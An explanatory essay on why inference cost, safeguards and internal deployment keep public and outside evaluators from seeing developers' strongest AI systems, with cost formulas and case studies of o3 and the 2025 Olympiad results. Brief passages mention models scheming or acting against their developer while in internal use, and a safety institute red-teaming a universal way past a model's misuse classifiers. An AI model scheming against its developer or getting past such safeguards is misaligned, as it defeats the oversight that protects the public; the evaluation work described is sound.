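# How inference cost limits the AI capabilities that the public and outside evaluators see

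## From trained model to public product: the background

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Its cost is the computing cost of a task, including all the text the model generates and all the attempts it makes. This cost is one reason the AI systems on sale are often weaker than the ones their developers have. A developer may find its strongest system too expensive to offer to millions of customers. It may also judge the system unsafe to release, or gain more by keeping it for its own staff. The public and most of the outside bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities then get a smaller or limited version, or no access at all.

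### Training, weights and inference

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of very large numbers of simple processing units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the network processes examples during training, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units to improve the output. These connection strengths are called weights. They are stored as, in effect, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. The survey puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

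A developer pays for a training run once and can spread that cost over all its users, but running the model, called inference, costs money every time. To answer a request, the chips pass the text through the network to compute one small piece of output, then repeat the calculation for each further piece. Apart from some savings on repeated input, the work done for one customer doesn't reduce the work for the next. Inference cost therefore grows with every user and every page of output.

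The small pieces are tokens, the units in which developers measure and price model use. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with about three-quarters of an English word. Customers pay for the tokens they send (input) and those the model generates (output). Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working that comes before the answer. These tokens are not part of the answer text that customers see, but OpenAI bills them as output. If a customer requests several answers to the same question, each one adds to the bill.

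Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a customer submits a 15,000-word report, about 20,000 tokens, and the model generates 40,000 reasoning tokens before a 750-word answer of 1,000 tokens. The customer pays 16 cents for the input, $1.60 for the reasoning and 4 cents for the visible answer, or $1.80 in total. Twenty separate attempts at the same task, at full price, would cost $36. These figures are prices, which differ from the developer's own computing costs, and the developer seldom publishes those.

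The hidden working affects how well a model performs as well as what the user pays. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements in capability came mostly from larger models and more training data, but those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the first long run) and from extra computing at the time of use. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on how much its user spends on each task. Many products have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Most of the scores Anthropic publishes for Fable 5.2 come from the highest effort available. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting runs the same weights but may well get worse results.

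### The forms in which one model can exist

After training a model, a developer can keep it private, share it with a few partners, sell it with or without limits, or use it to make a cheaper model.

| Form | What it is | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model | A model that runs only inside the company | The developer's staff and its own automated systems |
| Restricted model | A model that the developer offers outside the company, but not on the open market | Partners that the developer has chosen |
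| Model released in full | A model on offer without any limits that the developer does not face itself | The public, or any paying customer |
| Throttled version | A model on offer with limits on effort, usage or subject matter that the developer does not face | The public, or any paying customer |
| Distilled model | A cheaper model (the student) that a developer trains on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) | Whoever the developer allows; the teacher may stay internal |

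The first four forms can share the same weights, but a distilled model has its own, so it is a separate model derived from the stronger one.

Anthropic's Mythos models have passed through several of these forms within a year. The company finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and explained in the system card (a developer's report on one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. It offered the model only for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing. About 150 organisations received it, TechSpot reported, and they found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Less than three months after the restricted launch, a public version was on sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier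 position that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic described the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model in its June 2026 launch announcement. The difference was that Fable 5 had classifiers, separate AI systems that checked requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it as a fallback. The classifiers also covered distillation, to stop competitors from training their own models on Fable 5's answers.

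Anthropic's early figures showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, and the company considered Fable 5's performance in those sessions effectively equal to that of Mythos 5. This is reassuring for ordinary customers but much less so for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, because the remaining sessions are concentrated in the subjects they need to examine. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive hacking with the classifiers set to block requests outright, the model made no progress on the tasks. In the same announcement, the company said that Mythos 5, which has identical weights, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Outside the guarded subjects, the difference can be very small. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for the later Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2.

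Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and announced that subscribers would have it at no extra cost for only two weeks. After that, they would have to buy credits until the company had enough computing capacity to make the model a standard part of its subscriptions again. Anthropic attributed this limit on usage to its supply of computing, whereas it had justified restricting Mythos Preview by that model's capabilities. A developer can therefore limit models in the same family for different reasons within a few months, and cost does not explain every limit.

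Full releases are easiest to recognise among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model with as much computation as they can afford, and can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that runs only on a company's servers. The developer may still have a stronger model that it has not released.

The public knows least about internal models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, was the first long treatment of the subject. They define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and argue that the most advanced systems will be deployed this way first. Their reasoning is economic. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a model that can do part of it may be worth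 more inside the company than on the market, and it helps the leading company extend its lead. They expect that some systems will only ever be used internally, and that internal versions will differ from public ones in their safeguards and permissions. Much of this was a forecast in April 2025, and they acknowledge how little anyone outside the companies knew about actual practice.

AI companies sometimes disclose their strongest internal model. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained. If so, the gap in June 2026 between Anthropic's best finished model and its best public one, Fable 5, was due to safeguards, since the two had the same weights. However, such a claim applies only to the day it is published and leaves out any models still in training.

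### Who tests models from outside

An outside evaluator is a body independent of the developer that tests models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The two best known are government institutes. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. AISI tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

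Developers invite independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research to test particular models. METR measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. METR examined Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the company's own engineers. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to hire external commercial safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

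An evaluator usually sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and receives the output, without holding the weights. Access tends to begin shortly before release, or on release day along with everyone else's, and the time for testing can be very short. Anthropic described the testing window for AISI's first attempt to defeat Fable 5's safeguards as brief, though the institute made progress in that time towards a method that would work on any request.

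Some evaluators get more access than others. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced, unreleased models, and that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can therefore see past a throttled version, which a university researcher with a paid account cannot do. The announcement doesn't name the unreleased models, so the public learns little beyond the fact that they were tested.

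President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive them. Officials use a classified measure of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The White House completed its framework for the tests in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

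Access can change quickly, as it did for Britain's AISI in the autumn of 2026. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At about the same time, Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later in September, the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration had reportedly dropped the request by mid-October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The lack of an AISI result for a model from those weeks is therefore not evidence about the model itself.

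Even reliable access before release would leave much of the risk unaddressed, because a powerful model can do harm while it is still internal. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025, points out that developers' safety policies and the past work of AISI, Apollo and METR itself all centred on testing before public release. Such testing suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. With an internal AI model, there are other dangers: someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may act against its developer's intentions while the company is using it. METR still regards pre-release tests as necessary, but it wants testing for dangerous capabilities to come earlier, at the latest before a model is in wide use inside the company.

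### From a test result to the strongest system

If a released model can do a task, its developer has at least one system that can do it. A released model's failure is much weaker evidence about what the developer's strongest system can't do. The tested model may have been a distilled one, a classifier may have passed the request to a weaker model, or the test may have allowed too few tokens or attempts. The developer may also have a better model that no outsider has used. This problem is separate from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", the weak link between a model's test scores and its usefulness or danger in the real world. That gap would remain even if every evaluator could test the developer's best system.

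The first step in the judgement is to work out what the capability costs to run and exactly which system the evaluators tested. If it was a distilled model, the next step is to judge what it reveals about its teacher. The evaluation budget also needs checking, meaning the tokens, attempts, money and time that the test allowed on each task. The next steps are to find out why the developer held back anything stronger and to estimate how far ahead its internal models are. The last step is to consider what wider access would have shown, and to compare that with what the developer has disclosed and what the law requires it to disclose.

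## Working out what a capability costs to run

What a developer or customer spends to have a model do a task depends on three quantities:

cost per task = tokens per attempt × price per token × number of attempts

The price per token here is the average of the input and output prices, weighted by how many tokens of each the task uses. The Fable 5.2 example above cost $1.80 for about 61,000 tokens, or roughly $30 per million.

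The quantities multiply, so moderate differences in each can produce a very large difference in the total. Suppose a customer tries a task once with one model, while a developer uses a model that costs five times as much per token, lets it generate four times as many tokens per attempt, and makes five attempts. The developer spends 100 times as much as the customer. Both are ordinary ways to use a model, but the two may well reach different conclusions about whether AI can do the task.

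### What determines the price of a token

A larger model costs more to run. To produce one token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight used, so a model that uses ten times as many weights needs about ten times the arithmetic. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all the weights in memory.

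Reading a model's weights from memory often limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. An Nvidia H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes from its memory per second, so reading all the weights of a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. If the chip serves one customer at a time, its arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the time the developer pays for.

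Developers avoid most of this waste by batching, or processing many customers' requests together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for every request in the batch. With 35 requests in a batch, the chip reads 2 gigabytes per token instead of 70.

Long contexts limit the saving. The context is all the text that the model is working with in one request, and the chips keep intermediate results for every token of it in a store called the KV cache. They read this cache again for each new token, and each request has its own. The memory traffic per token is therefore:

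size of the weights ÷ number of requests in the batch + size of one request's cache

If each cache takes 2 gigabytes, a batch of 35 cuts traffic from 72 gigabytes per token to 4, but no batch size can cut it below 2. With a cache of 20 gigabytes, which a long document or many hours of work by an AI agent might require, the minimum rises to 20 gigabytes per token. Large caches also take up memory, so fewer requests fit into a batch. A long task therefore uses more tokens, and each token costs more to produce.

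Developers can also lower costs by accepting slower output. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off for several popular systems, accounting for limits on arithmetic, memory and the network between chips. For each cost per token, it finds the batch size and division of work among chips that give the fastest output. A research team running a job overnight can accept slower, cheaper output than a customer waiting for a reply can.

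Cost per token also depends on demand. A large model has to be spread over many chips, and the provider pays for all of them even if few requests arrive. *Observations about LLM inference pricing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a model needs a minimum number of users before anyone can serve it quickly at low cost. A model restricted to a few dozen partners may therefore cost more per token than it would if it were widely used.

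### List price and the developer's own cost

The only price outsiders can put into the formula is the developer's list price. The developer's cost per token could be much lower, since the list price may include a large profit margin. It could also be higher, if investors are covering losses while the company competes for customers.

The nearest thing to public evidence of what a capability costs to run comes from OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, Codex, describes AI use by OpenAI's own workers as "cheap at the margin" and reports that the company doesn't limit how much they use. This suggests that an extra token costs OpenAI less than a customer would pay for it, but the paper gives no figure. OpenAI may also set no limits because it considers the work worth the expense.

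Running a model for staff also has an opportunity cost, because chips that staff are using can't serve customers or train the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that new security rules in August restricted experiments with models of the GPT-6 Astra class, and within a week those models' allocation of chips had fallen by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, which suggests that a developer can quickly find other uses for its computing. When computing is this scarce, running a model for staff costs the developer whatever the next-best use would have brought in. If that use is selling tokens to customers, the true cost may be close to the list price.

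The absolute figures below use list prices, so they could be several times what a developer pays. Ratios between two budgets are more reliable, because a profit margin that applies equally to both cancels out.

### Cheap as research, unaffordable as a product

A capability can be affordable for its developer but out of reach for the developer's customers. Suppose a strong model needs 200,000 tokens to attempt a hard task, at $50 per million tokens. Each attempt costs $10. If the model succeeds about once in ten tries, and someone can recognise the successful attempt, a solution costs about $100.

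| Use | Tasks | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one task | 1 | $10 |
| Ten attempts at one task | 1 | $100 |
| A research project, ten attempts per task | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| A product with a million users, one task each per day | 1,000,000 a day | $100 million a day |

A leading developer can easily afford $100,000. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little over $100 million a day, so the whole research project would cost less than Anthropic spends in a minute and a half. The product would cost about as much as all of the company's computing. Even if the developer's own cost were only a fifth of the list price, this single feature would cost $20 million a day, and each user would have to pay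 about $600 a month to cover it.

Apart from price, a shortage of chips may limit how widely a capability can be used. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this in his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it, millions by one estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. New chips alone would not close that gap quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase would take about three years.

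The value of the result also differs between the two uses. A developer can choose the thousand tasks where success matters most, and a single result, such as a faster way to train models, may improve everything the company builds afterwards. A customer's solution usually benefits only that customer, so it has to be worth $100 by itself. Ord thinks the first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments time to study the systems before they were widely used. Outside researchers would benefit from that time only if the developer let them use the system, or at least told them about it.

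### How long until customers can afford it

The cost of a capability falls over time. If it falls r-fold every year, then after t years it is the original cost divided by r multiplied by itself t times, or r^t. A capability that now costs C times what customers will pay becomes affordable when r^t equals C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the delay in years:

t = ln C ÷ ln r

The difficult part is finding the right value of r. In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 13-fold a year, summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The estimate is based on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, at different dates over about three years. That cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after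 a year, a 13-fold reduction. At this rate, a 100-fold gap closes in ln 100 ÷ ln 13, or about 1.8 years.

Some capabilities became affordable much faster. GPQA Diamond, one of the five benchmarks, is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model. (Roodman and Bye call it o3, but OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini on the date they give.) Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. At that rate, about 80-fold a year, a 100-fold gap would close in roughly one year.

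The decline in cost also slows over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think that companies may charge a premium while few rivals can match the performance, then lose that premium to competition. If the decline slows steadily between those two rates, a new capability that costs 100 times an affordable amount would become affordable in about 1.4 years. Costs also fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than in the games, at 7- to 10-fold.

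Other researchers find slower declines. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with their benchmark scores, and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, which is only about 2.1-fold. The delays that follow from these estimates are very different:

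| Estimate | Annual fall in cost | Delay for a 10-fold gap | Delay for a 100-fold gap | Delay for a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, science test | about 80-fold | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.0 to 1.4 years | 2.0 to 2.9 years | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
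| Zhu, adjusted for quality | about 2.1-fold | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a score at each date, whereas Zhu's index follows prices across the whole market, including models that are poor value. A developer needs only one cheap way to provide a capability before selling it, so the 13-fold figure is the better guide to how soon customers might get it. Zhu's figure is closer to what the typical buyer has experienced.

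Dependence on benchmarks weakens all these estimates. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its size. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens as the price of each token fell. Estimates based on token prices alone, such as those in Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends*, can miss this. That study found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The newer 13-fold estimate uses the cost per question, which accounts for the extra tokens, but multiple-choice questions and chess puzzles are much simpler than the long, open-ended tasks that matter most in judging dangerous capabilities. The cost of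 those tasks could fall more slowly.

### A cheaper score is not a cheaper model

The 13-fold decline is in the price of reaching a fixed score, which different models reach at different times. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, is a newer model that matches its expensive predecessor's score on the science test. The price of any one model falls much more slowly. When Zhu compared each model's price only with its own earlier price, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. At that rate, a model that was 100 times too expensive would take 46 years to become affordable.

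Individual models do sometimes get cheaper quickly. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 by 20% to 80%, depending on the version, after using the model itself to make its serving more efficient. An 80% cut is a 5-fold reduction, which is smaller than the 13-fold fall in four months that the same newsletter gives for the cost of matching the older GPT-5.4's performance.

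When a capability becomes affordable, customers usually get a new model that matches the earlier, more expensive one on whatever the benchmark measures. The earlier model may never go on sale, and it could have had other abilities, including dangerous ones, that the cheaper model lacks and that nobody outside the company tested. A public model that catches up on a science test after 1.8 years is therefore good evidence about performance on that test but much weaker evidence about the earlier model's other abilities.

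Gundlach and colleagues found that running the most capable models has become more expensive even as each fixed level of performance has become cheaper. If developers continue to spend 100 times as much per task as their customers can, the public will remain about 1.8 years behind, because developers will have moved ahead by the time customers can afford today's capabilities.

### What staff and customers can spend

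OpenAI has published figures on its own staff's use of AI. At the start of 2026, the median member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median had passed $600 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median for October at $2,400 a day. The highest figure was up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The median's fourfold rise in about two months agrees with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

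The median researcher's $2,400 a day would pay for 24 of the $100 tasks in the example above, and would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure, so the people who run the most demanding experiments may use far more than the median.

Ordinary subscribers pay far less than this. In early 2025, Ord wrote that people were used to getting the same quality of AI assistance as everyone else for about a dollar a day, and that OpenAI had begun to charge ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. The median researcher's $2,400 a day is 240 times that higher price of roughly $10. If costs fall 13-fold a year, people paying $10 a day could afford the researcher's current usage in about 2.1 years. This comparison is rough because the subscription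 prices are older than the usage figures, and a heavy subscriber may get more tokens than the same money would buy at list prices.

A company that pays by the token can spend $2,400 a day per employee, and so can a well-funded evaluator, so the limit for released models is mostly what people are willing to pay. Johnston and colleagues also found large differences in how people use the same tool. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individuals. Fewer than 1% of individual users had tried Codex in the previous four weeks. Johnston and colleagues attribute much of this difference to working conditions, such as whether an agent can reach the relevant files and whether colleagues share what they have learned. Price is only part of why customers see less of what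 a model can do than its developer's staff do.

### Inference for customers and inference inside the laboratory

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that two ways of spending more on inference have very different consequences. A company can spend more at deployment, when the finished model works on a user's request, or during training, when the company uses a model's output to build the next model.

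Ord suggests a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in inference at deployment improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in the computing used for the first long training run. Using 100 times as much inference on a task therefore makes the model perform as if its developer had trained it with about 25 times as much computing. The rule doesn't always hold, because extra inference helps most when a task takes many steps or its answer is easy to check, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain point. That point can be far off, as OpenAI showed with its preview of o3, which used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

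Ord's main example of inference during training is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network could suggest a move at once, but it played much better when a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, so it could play nearly as well without searching. The improved network made the next round of searching stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle. The finished network was cheap to run, and an outsider could not have learned from its price per move that training it had taken an enormous amount of inference.

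OpenAI's internal inference now also includes running the agents that its researchers use every day to write code and monitor experiments. This use falls outside Ord's two categories, since the agents don't necessarily produce training data, but it has the same effect on what outsiders can see. When a company sells inference, it has to publish a price, and customers can count the tokens on their bills, notice usage limits and time the responses. Internal inference has no published price and no customers who can make these observations. Outsiders may learn a company's total spending on computing, as with Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic, but that total doesn't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research and training. OpenAI's figures for its researchers are unusually detailed, but the company publishes them voluntarily and could stop. They also leave out some agent use,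 and their dollar amounts exclude inference within training runs.

To use the delay formula, an outside evaluator needs C, the ratio between what a capability costs now and what customers would pay. For a released model, anyone can work out the cost from the price list and a count of tokens. For a capability that exists only inside a company, outsiders usually don't know the cost or even that the capability exists.

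## Identifying exactly which system was tested

Costs and test scores are only comparable if they belong to the same system, and a model's name doesn't guarantee that. OpenAI demonstrated one model called o3 and then sold a different one under the same name. Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names, with different safeguards. One name can also cover several effort settings at the same time. An evaluator therefore has to establish the exact configuration that produced a result before using it to judge a developer's strongest system.

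### OpenAI's two versions of o3

The o3 case is unusually well documented because the same organisation tested the model before and after its release. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's models had improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% on 100 tasks that the organisation keeps mostly private, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

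At OpenAI's direction, the smaller run used 6 attempts per task and the larger run used 1,024. The smaller run generated 33.5 million tokens and the larger run 5.7 billion. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so nearly all the extra computing went into more attempts. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system searched for an answer.

OpenAI had set no price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from other models' prices and revised the estimates twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the first estimate for the smaller configuration as $6,677 for 400 public tasks. Those tasks took 111 million tokens, so the assumed price was about $60 per million tokens, or $17 a task. Multiplying by 172 gives roughly $2,900 a task for the larger configuration. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model.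 *OpenAI's o3 costs, way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that this raised the estimate from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a task. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The estimates for the 100 tasks are now $26 each for the smaller run and $4,560 each for the larger one. (The smaller run on the public tasks is still listed at $66,772, which implies the March price.) The token counts did not change, so they are a better basis for comparing this run with any other.

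OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within a week. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the results for the released model:

| System | Setting | Tasks with an answer | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per task | 100 of 100 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per task | 100 of 100 | 87.5% |
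| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 100 of 100 | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 93 of 100 | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High effort | 37 of 100 | No valid score |

At high effort, most requests failed or timed out. The model answered about 30 of the 37 completed tasks correctly (82%). Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed all the missing tasks, to 93%, if it had solved them all. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, so the missing tasks were probably harder than average, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard for that reason. At medium effort, ARC Prize counted the seven missing answers as wrong, so the true score could have been as high as 60%.

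OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could process images as well as text, had less compute available for each task, and was trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but did not train the released model directly on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

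The drop shows that customers did not get the system that OpenAI had demonstrated. Someone who tested only the released model, at low or medium effort, would have underestimated what OpenAI could do four months earlier. The drop from 75.7% to 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 tasks per test, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 percentage points, and the drop is more than three times that.

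The cause of the drop is much harder to identify. OpenAI changed the model, the compute and the training together, and ARC Prize could not vary them one at a time. Training on the benchmark's own tasks may have raised the preview's score, so part of the drop may reflect less familiarity with the puzzles rather than less general ability. The results also don't show the best score the released o3 could reach. The preview's scores came from 6 or 1,024 attempts per task, and a customer who paid for as many attempts with the released model might have closed some of the gap.

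A similar discrepancy appeared on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 scored 25% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). When Epoch AI tested the released model in April, it scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing, a different set of problems or a better scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools.

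There is direct evidence that inference cost contributed to the gap. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 to be faster and more cost efficient than the version demonstrated in December, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Outsiders could measure the gap only because OpenAI had chosen to show the more expensive version first.

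### The Olympiad gold medals of 2025

Seven months after the o3 demonstration, OpenAI and Google announced results from systems that the public could not use. The results were from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems, for 35 of 42 points. Google announced the same score on 21 July, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

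The IMO's coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI did not enter the competition, but tested its system on the problems itself and had former medallists grade the answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, note that the official review covered only the answers, not the system or the underlying model. That review therefore confirms that Google's proofs were correct, but not which weights produced them or how much computing they took.

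Google also gave its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, help that ordinary users would not have. Luong and Lockhart describe extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of high-quality solutions for the model to consult, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said his company's model had received "very little" work specific to the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

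The companies also differed in what they released afterwards:

| System | Score on the 2025 IMO | Who graded it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 (83%) | Former medallists, for OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
| Google's gold-medal Deep Think | 35 of 42 (83%) | The IMO's coordinators | A small group of mathematicians, from August 2025 |
| Deep Think in the Gemini app | 61% | Google | Subscribers, from 1 August 2025 |
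| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model at the time | 13 of 42 (31%) | MathArena, a testing project | The public |

Google's release came only 11 days after its announcement. *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025) gives the release date and the price, $250 a month. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, first announced that the gold-medal model was now in the app, then corrected this to "a variation" of it in a post that Willison reproduces. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Google, 2025) explains that the gold-medal model takes hours to work through a hard problem, while the released one is faster, more practical for daily use and still at bronze-medal level. Subscribers could send it only a fixed number of requests a day.

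OpenAI released nothing comparable that summer. Alexander Wei, who led the project, described it as research and said that the company had no plans to release a model of this kind for months. He also said that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, was unrelated. *MathArena* (2025) evaluated more than 50 models, including GPT-5, and found that released models scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO problems. Later in the year, Tworek promised a "much better version" of the gold-medal model within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. Any version released to customers would therefore also differ from the system that took the test.

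Speed and running cost largely explain Google's choice, since few subscribers would want a product that takes hours per answer. OpenAI gave other reasons. Wei described the model as a research project, and Tworek said that public releases now have to be highly polished.

The scores make the gap look larger than it probably was. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that some public models had already done fairly well on the 2025 problems. Five of the six were easy or medium difficulty by IMO standards, and the sixth was extremely hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned substantial partial credit on three of the first five. A modest improvement could turn partial solutions into complete proofs and raise a score from 13 towards 35, but even a large improvement might not be enough to solve the sixth problem.

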